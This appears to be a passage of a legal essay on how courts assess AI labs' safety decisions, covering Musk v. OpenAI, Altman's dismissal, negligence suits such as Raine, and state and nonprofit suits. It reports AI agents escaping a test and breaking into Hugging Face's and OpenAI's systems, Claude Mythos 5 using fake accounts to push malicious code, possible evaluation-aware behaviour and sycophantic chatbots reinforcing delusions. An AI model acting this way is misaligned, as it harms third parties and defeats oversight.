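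The committee's power to stop a release gives a court the firmest rule to enforce. If the committee ordered a halt and OpenAI Group launched the model anyway, a judge could find a breach without understanding the model. California could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the memorandum, because both sides agreed to use that court for disputes. The state would not face the obstacles that stop most stockholders. But enforcement depends on the committee ordering a halt. If its members looked at the evidence and honestly decided to allow a dangerous model's release, the business judgment rule would protect them too.

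### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, brought the main lawsuit over its charitable duties. He sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business for private gain. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims in his original pleading, four of which were set for the first trial.

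Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 and offered an early trial instead. She considered it uncertain whether his donations had created a charitable trust, but found that he had standing to sue as a donor, which OpenAI continued to dispute.

On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. Her order is the fullest ruling on OpenAI's charitable obligations so far, and most of it concerns who may enforce them. OpenAI argued that donors give up their rights when they give. She rejected this, relying on *Holt*, a newer statement of trust law that expressly lets donors sue, and a 2005 case in which a donor sued UCLA over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Musk had given most of his money through funds that legally owned it before passing it on to OpenAI.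 She held that he still had standing, because otherwise a great many charitable gifts would be much harder to enforce.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Musk said he had given it on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. OpenAI had its assets and main operations in California, so she also rejected the argument that its Delaware charter kept California's charity statute out of the case. An AI lab's directors can therefore owe duties under one state's corporate law while the charity's property is subject to another state's trust law.

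The facts in her order show why it mattered whether OpenAI had changed its means or abandoned its mission. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Investors' profits were capped, but at more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after investors reached the cap. OpenAI said it could not raise enough money through donations. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop that took over the museum and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

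If OpenAI's purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, a for-profit subsidiary could be a legitimate way to fund that work, and directors would have wide discretion over the subsidiary's terms. But if Musk's gifts came on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, those conditions were part of its purpose, and the directors could no more abandon them than the directors of Queen of Angels could stop running a hospital.

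*OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported that the parties had agreed to separate liability from remedies and to let the jury advise the judge on liability. The trial began on April 27. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide the merits. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

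Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust, so his claim was late if he knew, or should have known, the important facts before August 2021. Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." He argued that he understood the full extent of the change only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public in early 2023.

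The verdict left these questions undecided:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, and on what conditions;
- whether OpenAI's move to a for-profit business broke that trust or was a permissible way to pursue the mission;
- whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves;
- whether Musk's own conduct, including his efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, should have barred his claims;
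- whether Microsoft had knowingly helped with a breach;
- what a court could order if Musk won, although his expert had begun to testify that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from his donations.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality." William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called it a substantive finding that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt is right that the jurors had to judge what Musk knew and when. But they made no finding about whether OpenAI had followed its mission, and Gonzalez Rogers had kept AI safety largely out of the trial.

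Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A week after the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing both an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. The rest of the case was still active in August, when Musk answered OpenAI's counterclaims, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). A party normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal. No appeals court ruling on the verdict had appeared by early December.

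Musk's chances on appeal look poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh says successful grounds for appealing such a finding are very rare. An appeals court would also give considerable weight to the trial judge's view of what Musk knew. If he won, there would probably be another trial, which could finally reach the charitable trust claim.

The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California allows its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim over the 2019 transfers could remain timely until 2029. Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, but he did so in reliance on what OpenAI had told him, and he expressly reserved his other rights. (His November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face incident relies on different laws.)

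### Business judgment in the Musk case

OpenAI did not make business judgment a central defense. In its April 2025 answer, it raised twelve defenses to the charitable trust claim, including Musk's lack of standing, his delay and the absence of any trust, but not business judgment (OpenAI, 2025). It also did not cite business judgment when it asked for judgment without a trial that October (OpenAI, 2025).

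Between those filings, OpenAI answered a new version of the complaint with 55 defenses. Gonzalez Rogers struck 16 of them in July 2025, complaining that both sides had "over-litigated" the case. The struck defenses included lateness and unclean hands, but both were back in the case by the trial. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) does not mention business judgment in its account of the July order, and neither the January 2026 order nor the verdict addressed it.

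OpenAI had good reasons not to rely on the business judgment rule. The rule protects a choice that directors had the power to make, and Musk mainly argued that the conditions on his gifts had taken that power away. The rule would not have helped OpenAI if he was right, and OpenAI would not have needed it if he was wrong, since there was then no trust. OpenAI (2025) took the same position outside court in a May letter to Bonta, disputing that it had breached "a purported charitable trust."

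A business judgment defense would also have drawn attention to the executives' finances. Directors lose deference when they have a personal stake in a decision, and Brockman's share of the for-profit company was worth $30 billion, according to trial evidence. In 2017, he wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that later did business with OpenAI. None of this proves disloyalty, but a lawyer who could win by showing that the suit was filed too late would have reason to avoid the subject.

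At trial, OpenAI still made what was in substance a business judgment argument. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. The argument may have influenced how the jurors saw the case, but they could not have relied on it to decide when Musk learned the facts.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

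No court reviewed the Foundation's decision to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Four of the nonprofit's six directors removed him on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous model, but their job was to keep the company faithful to its mission, and they thought they could not do that if they could not trust what he told them.

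A judge would very probably have upheld the four directors' dismissal of Altman. Choosing a chief executive is among the clearest examples of business judgment, and none of the directors stood to make an obvious profit from removing him. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board and had bought into a company that put the mission ahead of their returns. Altman had told Musk in 2019 that all of them were "clear that they should never expect a profit."

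After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason to want him back, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned on November 21. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. Channels Television's *Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit* (2026) attributes his return to pressure from employees. In its answer to Musk's complaint, OpenAI admitted the date of Altman's return but denied Musk's account of a pressure campaign by Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

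Deference would also have protected the directors' decision to reinstate Altman. A nonprofit that had lost its staff could have done little to shape AGI, so the directors could rationally conclude that taking him back served the mission better than keeping him out. An attorney general would have had to show that they had abandoned the mission, and they could have replied that they were saving what remained of it. The directors were free to fire Altman or to reinstate him, but employees and Microsoft were also free to put so much pressure on them that they could not sustain the firing.

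Musk's lawyers spent hours of the 2026 trial presenting the episode as evidence that Altman was dishonest and had stopped serving the charity, but the jurors did not have to decide whether they agreed.

Critics thought the 2023 board had used its authority unwisely. The 2025 terms give the Safety and Security Committee clearer authority and give two attorneys general a reason to defend it. A court could order OpenAI to obey the committee and keep a model off the market, but it could not make researchers stay at a company that could no longer release its most valuable product, or stop Microsoft or anyone else from hiring them.

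## Lawsuits in which business judgment is no defense

The business judgment rule applies only to claims that directors or officers breached a duty to their own organization, its stockholders or its charitable purpose. Every claim discussed so far is of that kind. If a person injured by a model sues the lab for being careless toward them, the lab can't defend itself by showing that its directors were informed, disinterested and trying to help the company. It also can't use that defense against a customer whom it misled about safety, or against a state enforcing its laws.

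The defendant in these cases is usually the company, which is responsible for what its employees do at work. The plaintiff doesn't need to own stock, make a demand on the board or work out which executive approved the release. Executives can be sued too. In *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986), the board of a California condominium association made a resident disconnect outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary, and an intruder attacked her that night. California's Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, because their duty to the association was separate from the ordinary duty not to injure people. The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable in a suit over ChatGPT. An exculpation clause would not help him, since it covers only what directors and officers owe the company and its stockholders.

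### Reasonable care

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Ordinary carelessness is enough, whereas a Delaware judge reviewing directors' care looks for gross negligence. The jury in an injury case decides for itself what a reasonable company would have done.

The federal judge Learned Hand suggested a way to think about this in *Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the invented example used earlier, the early release was worth $2 billion to the lab and carried a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $300 billion. If six more weeks of testing would have prevented the accident, the lab saved $2 billion by imposing an expected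 loss of $3 billion on other people, which is careless by Hand's test. The stockholders still came out $1.9 billion ahead on average, so the same release could be negligent toward the public and a perfectly good decision for the company. (Real juries rarely get numbers like these. They usually hear a general instruction about reasonable care.)

Under Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a lab could be held liable even if its rivals test no more than it does. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing storm warnings that working radio receivers would have picked up. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand held these owners responsible because receivers were cheap and reliable and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. He added that "courts must in the end say what is required."

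*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on this ruling to argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force. This slightly overstates their force, because a jury may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what careful developers do but can also reject it as too lax or too strict. *The T.J. Hooper* does weaken two arguments that labs like to make: that every major lab has trouble containing its models, and that a lab adds little danger because its competitors are just as dangerous. The ruling helps a plaintiff most when the lab skipped an existing, affordable test. It helps much less when the plaintiff's complaint is that nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, because then there was no available precaution comparable to the radios in that case.

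A lab's own safety policy is also useful evidence. If the example lab promised in writing to finish its tests before every release and then shipped six weeks early, the jury would have evidence of what the lab itself thought care required. Breaking an internal policy doesn't prove negligence, but courts often let juries consider it. This gives labs a reason to write policies that promise less. California's SB 53 limits that somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. California juries may presume negligence when a defendant violates a safety law meant to prevent the injury in question. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, supports that presumption.

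The safety team's written objection has opposite effects in the two kinds of lawsuit. Suppose the directors read it, discussed it for an hour and voted to release the model anyway. The minutes help the directors against a stockholder because they show an informed board, but they also help an injured user prove that the lab knew about the danger. In California they could support punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of something like a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Boards are usually advised to document everything, but this is good advice only if the documented reasons would also make sense to a jury.

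Negligence law leaves some large losses uncompensated. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover lost income without an injury or property damage. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops across the state might lose a lot of money and have no negligence claim.

### *Raine* and the testing of GPT-4o

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the real case closest to the early release. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August, with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

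Most of their complaint is about what the chatbot told their son, but part of it is about the launch date. They allege that Altman moved the release of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event. They say this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that he overruled employees who wanted more time. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed some of the tests into a week. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners on safety.

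The wish to get ahead of Google, which would count in OpenAI's favor as an ordinary business purpose in a stockholder suit, is a motive for carelessness in the Raines' suit. The Raines' difficulty is causation, because they have to persuade a jury that further testing would have revealed the danger to their son and that OpenAI would have acted on it. The compressed tests that the *Post* described looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and several more weeks of them might have shown nothing about how the model treated a distressed teenager over thousands of messages. The parents may do better by arguing that OpenAI ran too few tests of long conversations, since OpenAI acknowledged on the day they sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

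OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Raine had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The design-defect claim may make some of the dispute over testing unnecessary, because a jury would look mainly at the product and less at how carefully the company made it. But courts are still working out whether a chatbot counts as a product.

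Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations about the release. *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (MLex, 2025) quotes lawyers for seven of them, who say OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative." In March 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide because it overlapped with a recently consolidated action in state court (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). The Raines' case is probably part of that consolidated action, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI released GPT-4o carelessly. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

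Some of the plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that the chatbot fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She says she reported him and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. She claims only that OpenAI could foresee the danger to her and did too little about it, so her suit does not depend on the terms of use or OpenAI's stock price.

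### California's suit and the line between choosing and misleading

California sued OpenAI Group and the nonprofit Foundation that controls it on November 16, 2026, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The suit grew out of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. It rests on two bodies of California law.

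The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement that is likely to deceive the public can violate it even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly described its safeguards as robust, with close monitoring and secure test environments. According to the state, the company was meanwhile removing protections from experimental models, testing them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment and continuing despite evidence that the models could get out. The state also alleges similar attacks on other organizations and one on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which agents gained administrator-level access. It accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material.

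Public nuisance, the other basis, covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, traditionally a road or a river. California's theory is that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Its courts have already applied the doctrine broadly. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay for removing lead paint hazards from older homes, because the companies had promoted the paint while knowing of the danger. Other states are more cautious. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, saying that nuisance law should not be used to regulate products.

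California seeks civil penalties, an injunction, abatement (removing the hazard or paying for its removal) and other equitable relief. It must still prove its allegations. In The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta says that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags." A stockholder who brought an oversight claim would have to prove something very close to saying that particular directors disregarded red flags. Bonta's task is easier because, if OpenAI told the public that it was watching its models constantly and it was not, the statement was misleading whether its engineers ignored the warnings or missed them.

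Deception law lets a lab decide how much safety work to do but forbids it to misdescribe that work. The example lab could cut its safety research from 20% of its computing power to 4% with little risk from stockholder suits. If its website still advertised 20%, a state could sue over that claim, but the lab could fix the problem by correcting the website and leaving the research at 4%. This is the main weakness of deception claims as a safety measure, since a company that promises little is hard to sue for deception. SB 53 reduces this weakness because it also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

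Other states rely on similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. Eight more states sued in October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

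Investors can also sue over misleading safety statements. The main federal rule against securities fraud requires proof that the company lied or was reckless. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, buyers in the public offering can sue without that proof, so Anthropic's S-1 exposes it to claims from people who bought shares in November. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague phrases such as "committed to safety," but a statement that a lab completes certain tests before every release is specific enough to be false. These suits compensate investors for overpaying, so they don't help when a company accurately describes a dangerous model. That is why companies fill their filings with warnings. One of Anthropic's warnings has already been used as evidence against the company in a different lawsuit.

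### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

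- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that the company may be unable to contain.

The last two describe past events, but the first two describe the companies' business plans, and no California statute specifically bans either. The nonprofits therefore depend heavily on public nuisance. A private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, but the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws as unlawful business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters story published by Tuoi Tre News, reports that the plaintiffs cite both past incidents and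 future harm as the nuisance.

The advocacy groups want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) says the order would target systems more capable than today's and would also bar AI from autonomously doing or directing research into them. Under that description, existing products could apparently stay on sale.

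The nonprofits must show an injury of their own, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. Swenson reports that they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, provided that the organization spent the money on its existing mission and not on preparing to sue. So the nonprofits may well have standing, though a small stockholder bringing a similar claim in Delaware would not.

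Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* consists of the companies' own words. It quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly," and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are good evidence that the companies foresaw serious danger, but weaker evidence that any particular model will cause it.

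Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately answer Reuters.

### Damages and injunctions

| Plaintiff | Main claims | What the plaintiff can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person | Negligence, defective product | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Investor | Misleading statements | Investment losses |
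| California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Civil penalties, injunction, abatement |
| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, nuisance and others | Civil penalties, damages, surrender of profits, injunction |
| The four nonprofits | Unfair competition | Injunction, but no damages |

Courts award damages after a decision has been made, but the prospect of paying them can change the decision. If the example lab had to pay for all the harm it caused, $3 billion of expected liability would turn its stockholders' average gain of $1.9 billion from the early release into a loss of $1.1 billion. A board that cared only about money would then wait the six weeks without a judge ordering it to.

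This works only if the lab can pay. Suppose instead that the release carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected harm would be $5 billion, but a lab worth $500 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss would be at most $50 million. That loss would not delay a release that gained the lab $2 billion. This problem, which Anthropic's remark about insurance illustrates, is the best argument for stopping some decisions in advance. Congress addressed a related problem for nuclear power in 1957, when it capped operators' liability at a level tied to available insurance. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits what victims can collect but not the damage a meltdown could do.

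An injunction requires the judge to decide what the lab may build. A judge could manage some orders, such as telling OpenAI to keep test agents off the open internet, preserve its logs and pay for an outside monitor, and could later check whether it had complied. An order the eight states want would be much harder to supervise. Besides penalties, they have asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, Tuoi Tre News reports. Researchers disagree about what that means or how to verify it. The nonprofits' proposed limit on more capable systems would also be hard to apply, because a new model can be better than the last at chemistry but worse at hacking.

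Florida has gone furthest toward obtaining a court order. A federal judge returned its suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had themselves "asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the motion had anything to do with the pause, but a lawsuit can pressure a company to change course long before a judge rules.

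The companies have serious objections to a freeze, beginning with causation. Many of the harms in these cases depended on a person's choice, such as that of the gunman in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Plaintiffs reply that the law has long held people responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable acts by others. They have an even simpler reply about Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents did the damage without an outsider's involvement, but that reply works only against OpenAI. The incidents in the opening paragraph of the nonprofits' complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a judge would need evidence about Google or Meta to freeze either company.

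The companies can also argue that the gravest harm is speculative, since courts do not normally issue injunctions against something that only might happen. The nonprofits answer that the defendants' own estimates of the odds of disaster are intolerably high, and that nobody can wait for proof because the disaster would leave no one to sue. I think neither side is quite right.

A small chance of an enormous harm can justify an order, but Amodei's 25% refers to the future of AI in general. A judge would need to know how much freezing five American developers would reduce that risk, which might be very little if the work moved to other companies or countries.

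The objection most likely to succeed is that a freeze is a matter for legislatures. California's lawmakers considered catastrophic risk when they passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over licensing. New York's lawmakers removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases from the RAISE Act. California judges may decline to hear an unfair competition claim if it would draw them into complex economic policy or require an order that is too burdensome to supervise, and a freeze on frontier AI would arguably do both. The nonprofits write that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products." They can add that a legislature doesn't approve something by failing to ban it, and that Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though Congress had not required them. That reply is strong enough to support damages or an order about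 secure testing, but it is much less likely to persuade a single trial judge in San Francisco to order a freeze.

The companies would risk liability if they instead agreed among themselves to pause. A separate lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Business judgment is no defense to an antitrust claim either, and good intentions may not be enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The example lab can withhold its model on its own and expect deference from a Delaware court, but if it agreed with its rivals that they would all withhold their models, it might have to defend the decision to a jury.

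## Whether judges can assess technical safety claims

A judge deciding whether to freeze frontier models, or whether a release was reckless, will read a great deal about evaluations and safeguards, probably without any training in computer science. People who favor deference often treat this lack of training as decisive.

1. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a technical question.
2. Judges are generalists who lack the training to answer it.
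3. The experts who could help them disagree with one another.
4. A judge who cannot tell which expert is right should leave the decision to the directors.

This argument is separate from the business judgment rule, which would protect directors even if judges were experts in machine learning. It matters most where the rule does not protect a lab, as in a negligence suit or a trial over the fairness of a deal involving a conflict of interest.

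Only part of the decision to release a model is technical. A judge can check a calendar and a server log to see whether the lab finished its scheduled tests. Machine learning researchers also have no special authority on whether $2 billion is worth a small chance of a deadly accident, because that depends on how much danger strangers should bear. Technical expertise matters for questions such as what a test measured and how well its result predicts the model's behavior among millions of users.

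Judges are generalists, but they already decide whether a chip infringes a patent and whether a drug causes birth defects, and nobody proposes to excuse drug companies from such suits because the chemistry is hard. Delaware's company-law judges do this kind of work too. In 2018 Laster, who later decided the Meta case, held a trial over whether the drug maker Akorn's laboratory data was so unreliable that a buyer could abandon a $4.3 billion merger. He heard competing evidence about the data, found the problems pervasive, put their cost at about $900 million and let the buyer go. However, Laster could measure Akorn against its regulators' detailed rules about laboratory records, and a judge in an AI case would have much less to measure a company against.

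AI experts do disagree, sometimes about the same incident. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. But both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. A court could accept that finding and hear argument only about why the newer models behaved better.

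Even a judge who could not follow the technical evidence would not need a special rule of deference, because the burden of proof already determines who loses when the judge is unsure. In AI cases, as in others, that is normally the plaintiff. When conflicted directors have to prove that a deal was fair, it is the directors. If a board of investors and retired executives overrode the lab's own safety team, respect for expertise would favor the team.

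### Screening, neutral experts and special masters

American courts rely mostly on experts the two sides hire. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), quotes an 1872 complaint that summoning experts for both sides "ends only in utter darkness." Courts have developed several ways to get clearer testimony from these experts.

Federal judges screen expert witnesses before they testify. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the witness is qualified and the opinion is relevant and reliable. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), concerned whether a nausea drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been reviewed by other scientists, how often the method errs, what standards control its use, and how widely the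 field accepts it. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1999. California's state courts have their own version, which lets judges exclude speculative testimony.

Some AI evidence would pass this screen easily. For example, a lab could give one group of volunteers its model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. An expert could explain the method and margin of error much as a drug company's expert would. A judge might well exclude a forecast that the model will eventually escape human control, because it has no known error rate. Two careful experts can also pass the screen and still contradict each other. The Court of Chancery has no jury to protect from bad science, so its judges can admit doubtful testimony and decide later how much weight to give it.

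Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Delaware has a similar rule. Judges seldom do this. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed such an expert. In the best-known example, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 for the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Two years later, the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the immune diseases the plaintiffs complained of. An AI panel would have to work faster, because the model might be obsolete in two years. The panel would also be harder to staff, because most people with current knowledge of frontier models have worked for a lab, depend on one for access, or have argued publicly about the dangers.

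A judge can also appoint a special master, an outsider who handles part of a case, but there are limits to what a judge can delegate. When the judge in an early Microsoft antitrust case referred the main issues to the law professor Lawrence Lessig, an appeals court revoked the referral in 1998. In an AI case a master would be most useful for managing evidence. Results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon should not go into a public court file, and a master with technical training could examine them in private and tell the judge which ones matter.

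### Whether judges should study the science

Two prominent judges disagreed in the 1970s about how closely courts should examine scientific evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued rules requiring refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. A statute let it restrict fuel additives that "will endanger the public health," but people also took in lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from car exhaust. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit went through the medical evidence and set the rules aside, but the full court restored them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

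Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to restore the rules but objected to the panel's method. He thought that judges who weigh studies for themselves reach plausible but simplistic conclusions, and he called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to improve the agency's procedures so that it disclosed its evidence, gave critics a chance to respond and explained its choice. But he accepted that a court could sometimes find a technical decision irrational.

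Harold Leventhal, who also voted to restore the rules, thought Bazelon was inviting judges to give up. He pointed out that judges in patent cases learn the technology they need, and that agency cases require less of them. Judges must understand enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning is rational, and if it is, they must uphold the decision even if they would have decided differently. He said that approving a decision without that understanding would be a "charade." His position was "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He added that Congress could set up specialized courts if the technical difficulties became too great. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in an old report on science policy that judges' lack of expertise was a major argument for a separate environmental court.

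Later evidence partly supported Bazelon. Three of the dissenters, who had studied the evidence closely, quoted a White House science official's letter denying that airborne lead at the levels found in cities was correlated with lead in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded gasoline fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third. But the judges in the majority had studied the evidence closely too. Leventhal thought the panel's judges were perfectly able to follow the studies and had erred because they were confused about how much certainty to demand from the agency.

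Both positions could help a stockholder of an AI lab. Bazelon's questions about procedure resemble those Delaware judges already ask when deciding whether a board was informed. Leventhal's approach would let the judge notice that a risk report's conclusion didn't follow from its test results, which a review of procedure alone wouldn't reveal.

The Supreme Court has since told judges to be cautious. In 1978 it held that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires, reversing a nuclear power decision written by Bazelon. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983) it upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume permanent storage of certain nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, although the commission admitted that this was uncertain. The Court wrote that a judge must generally be "at its most deferential" when an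 agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

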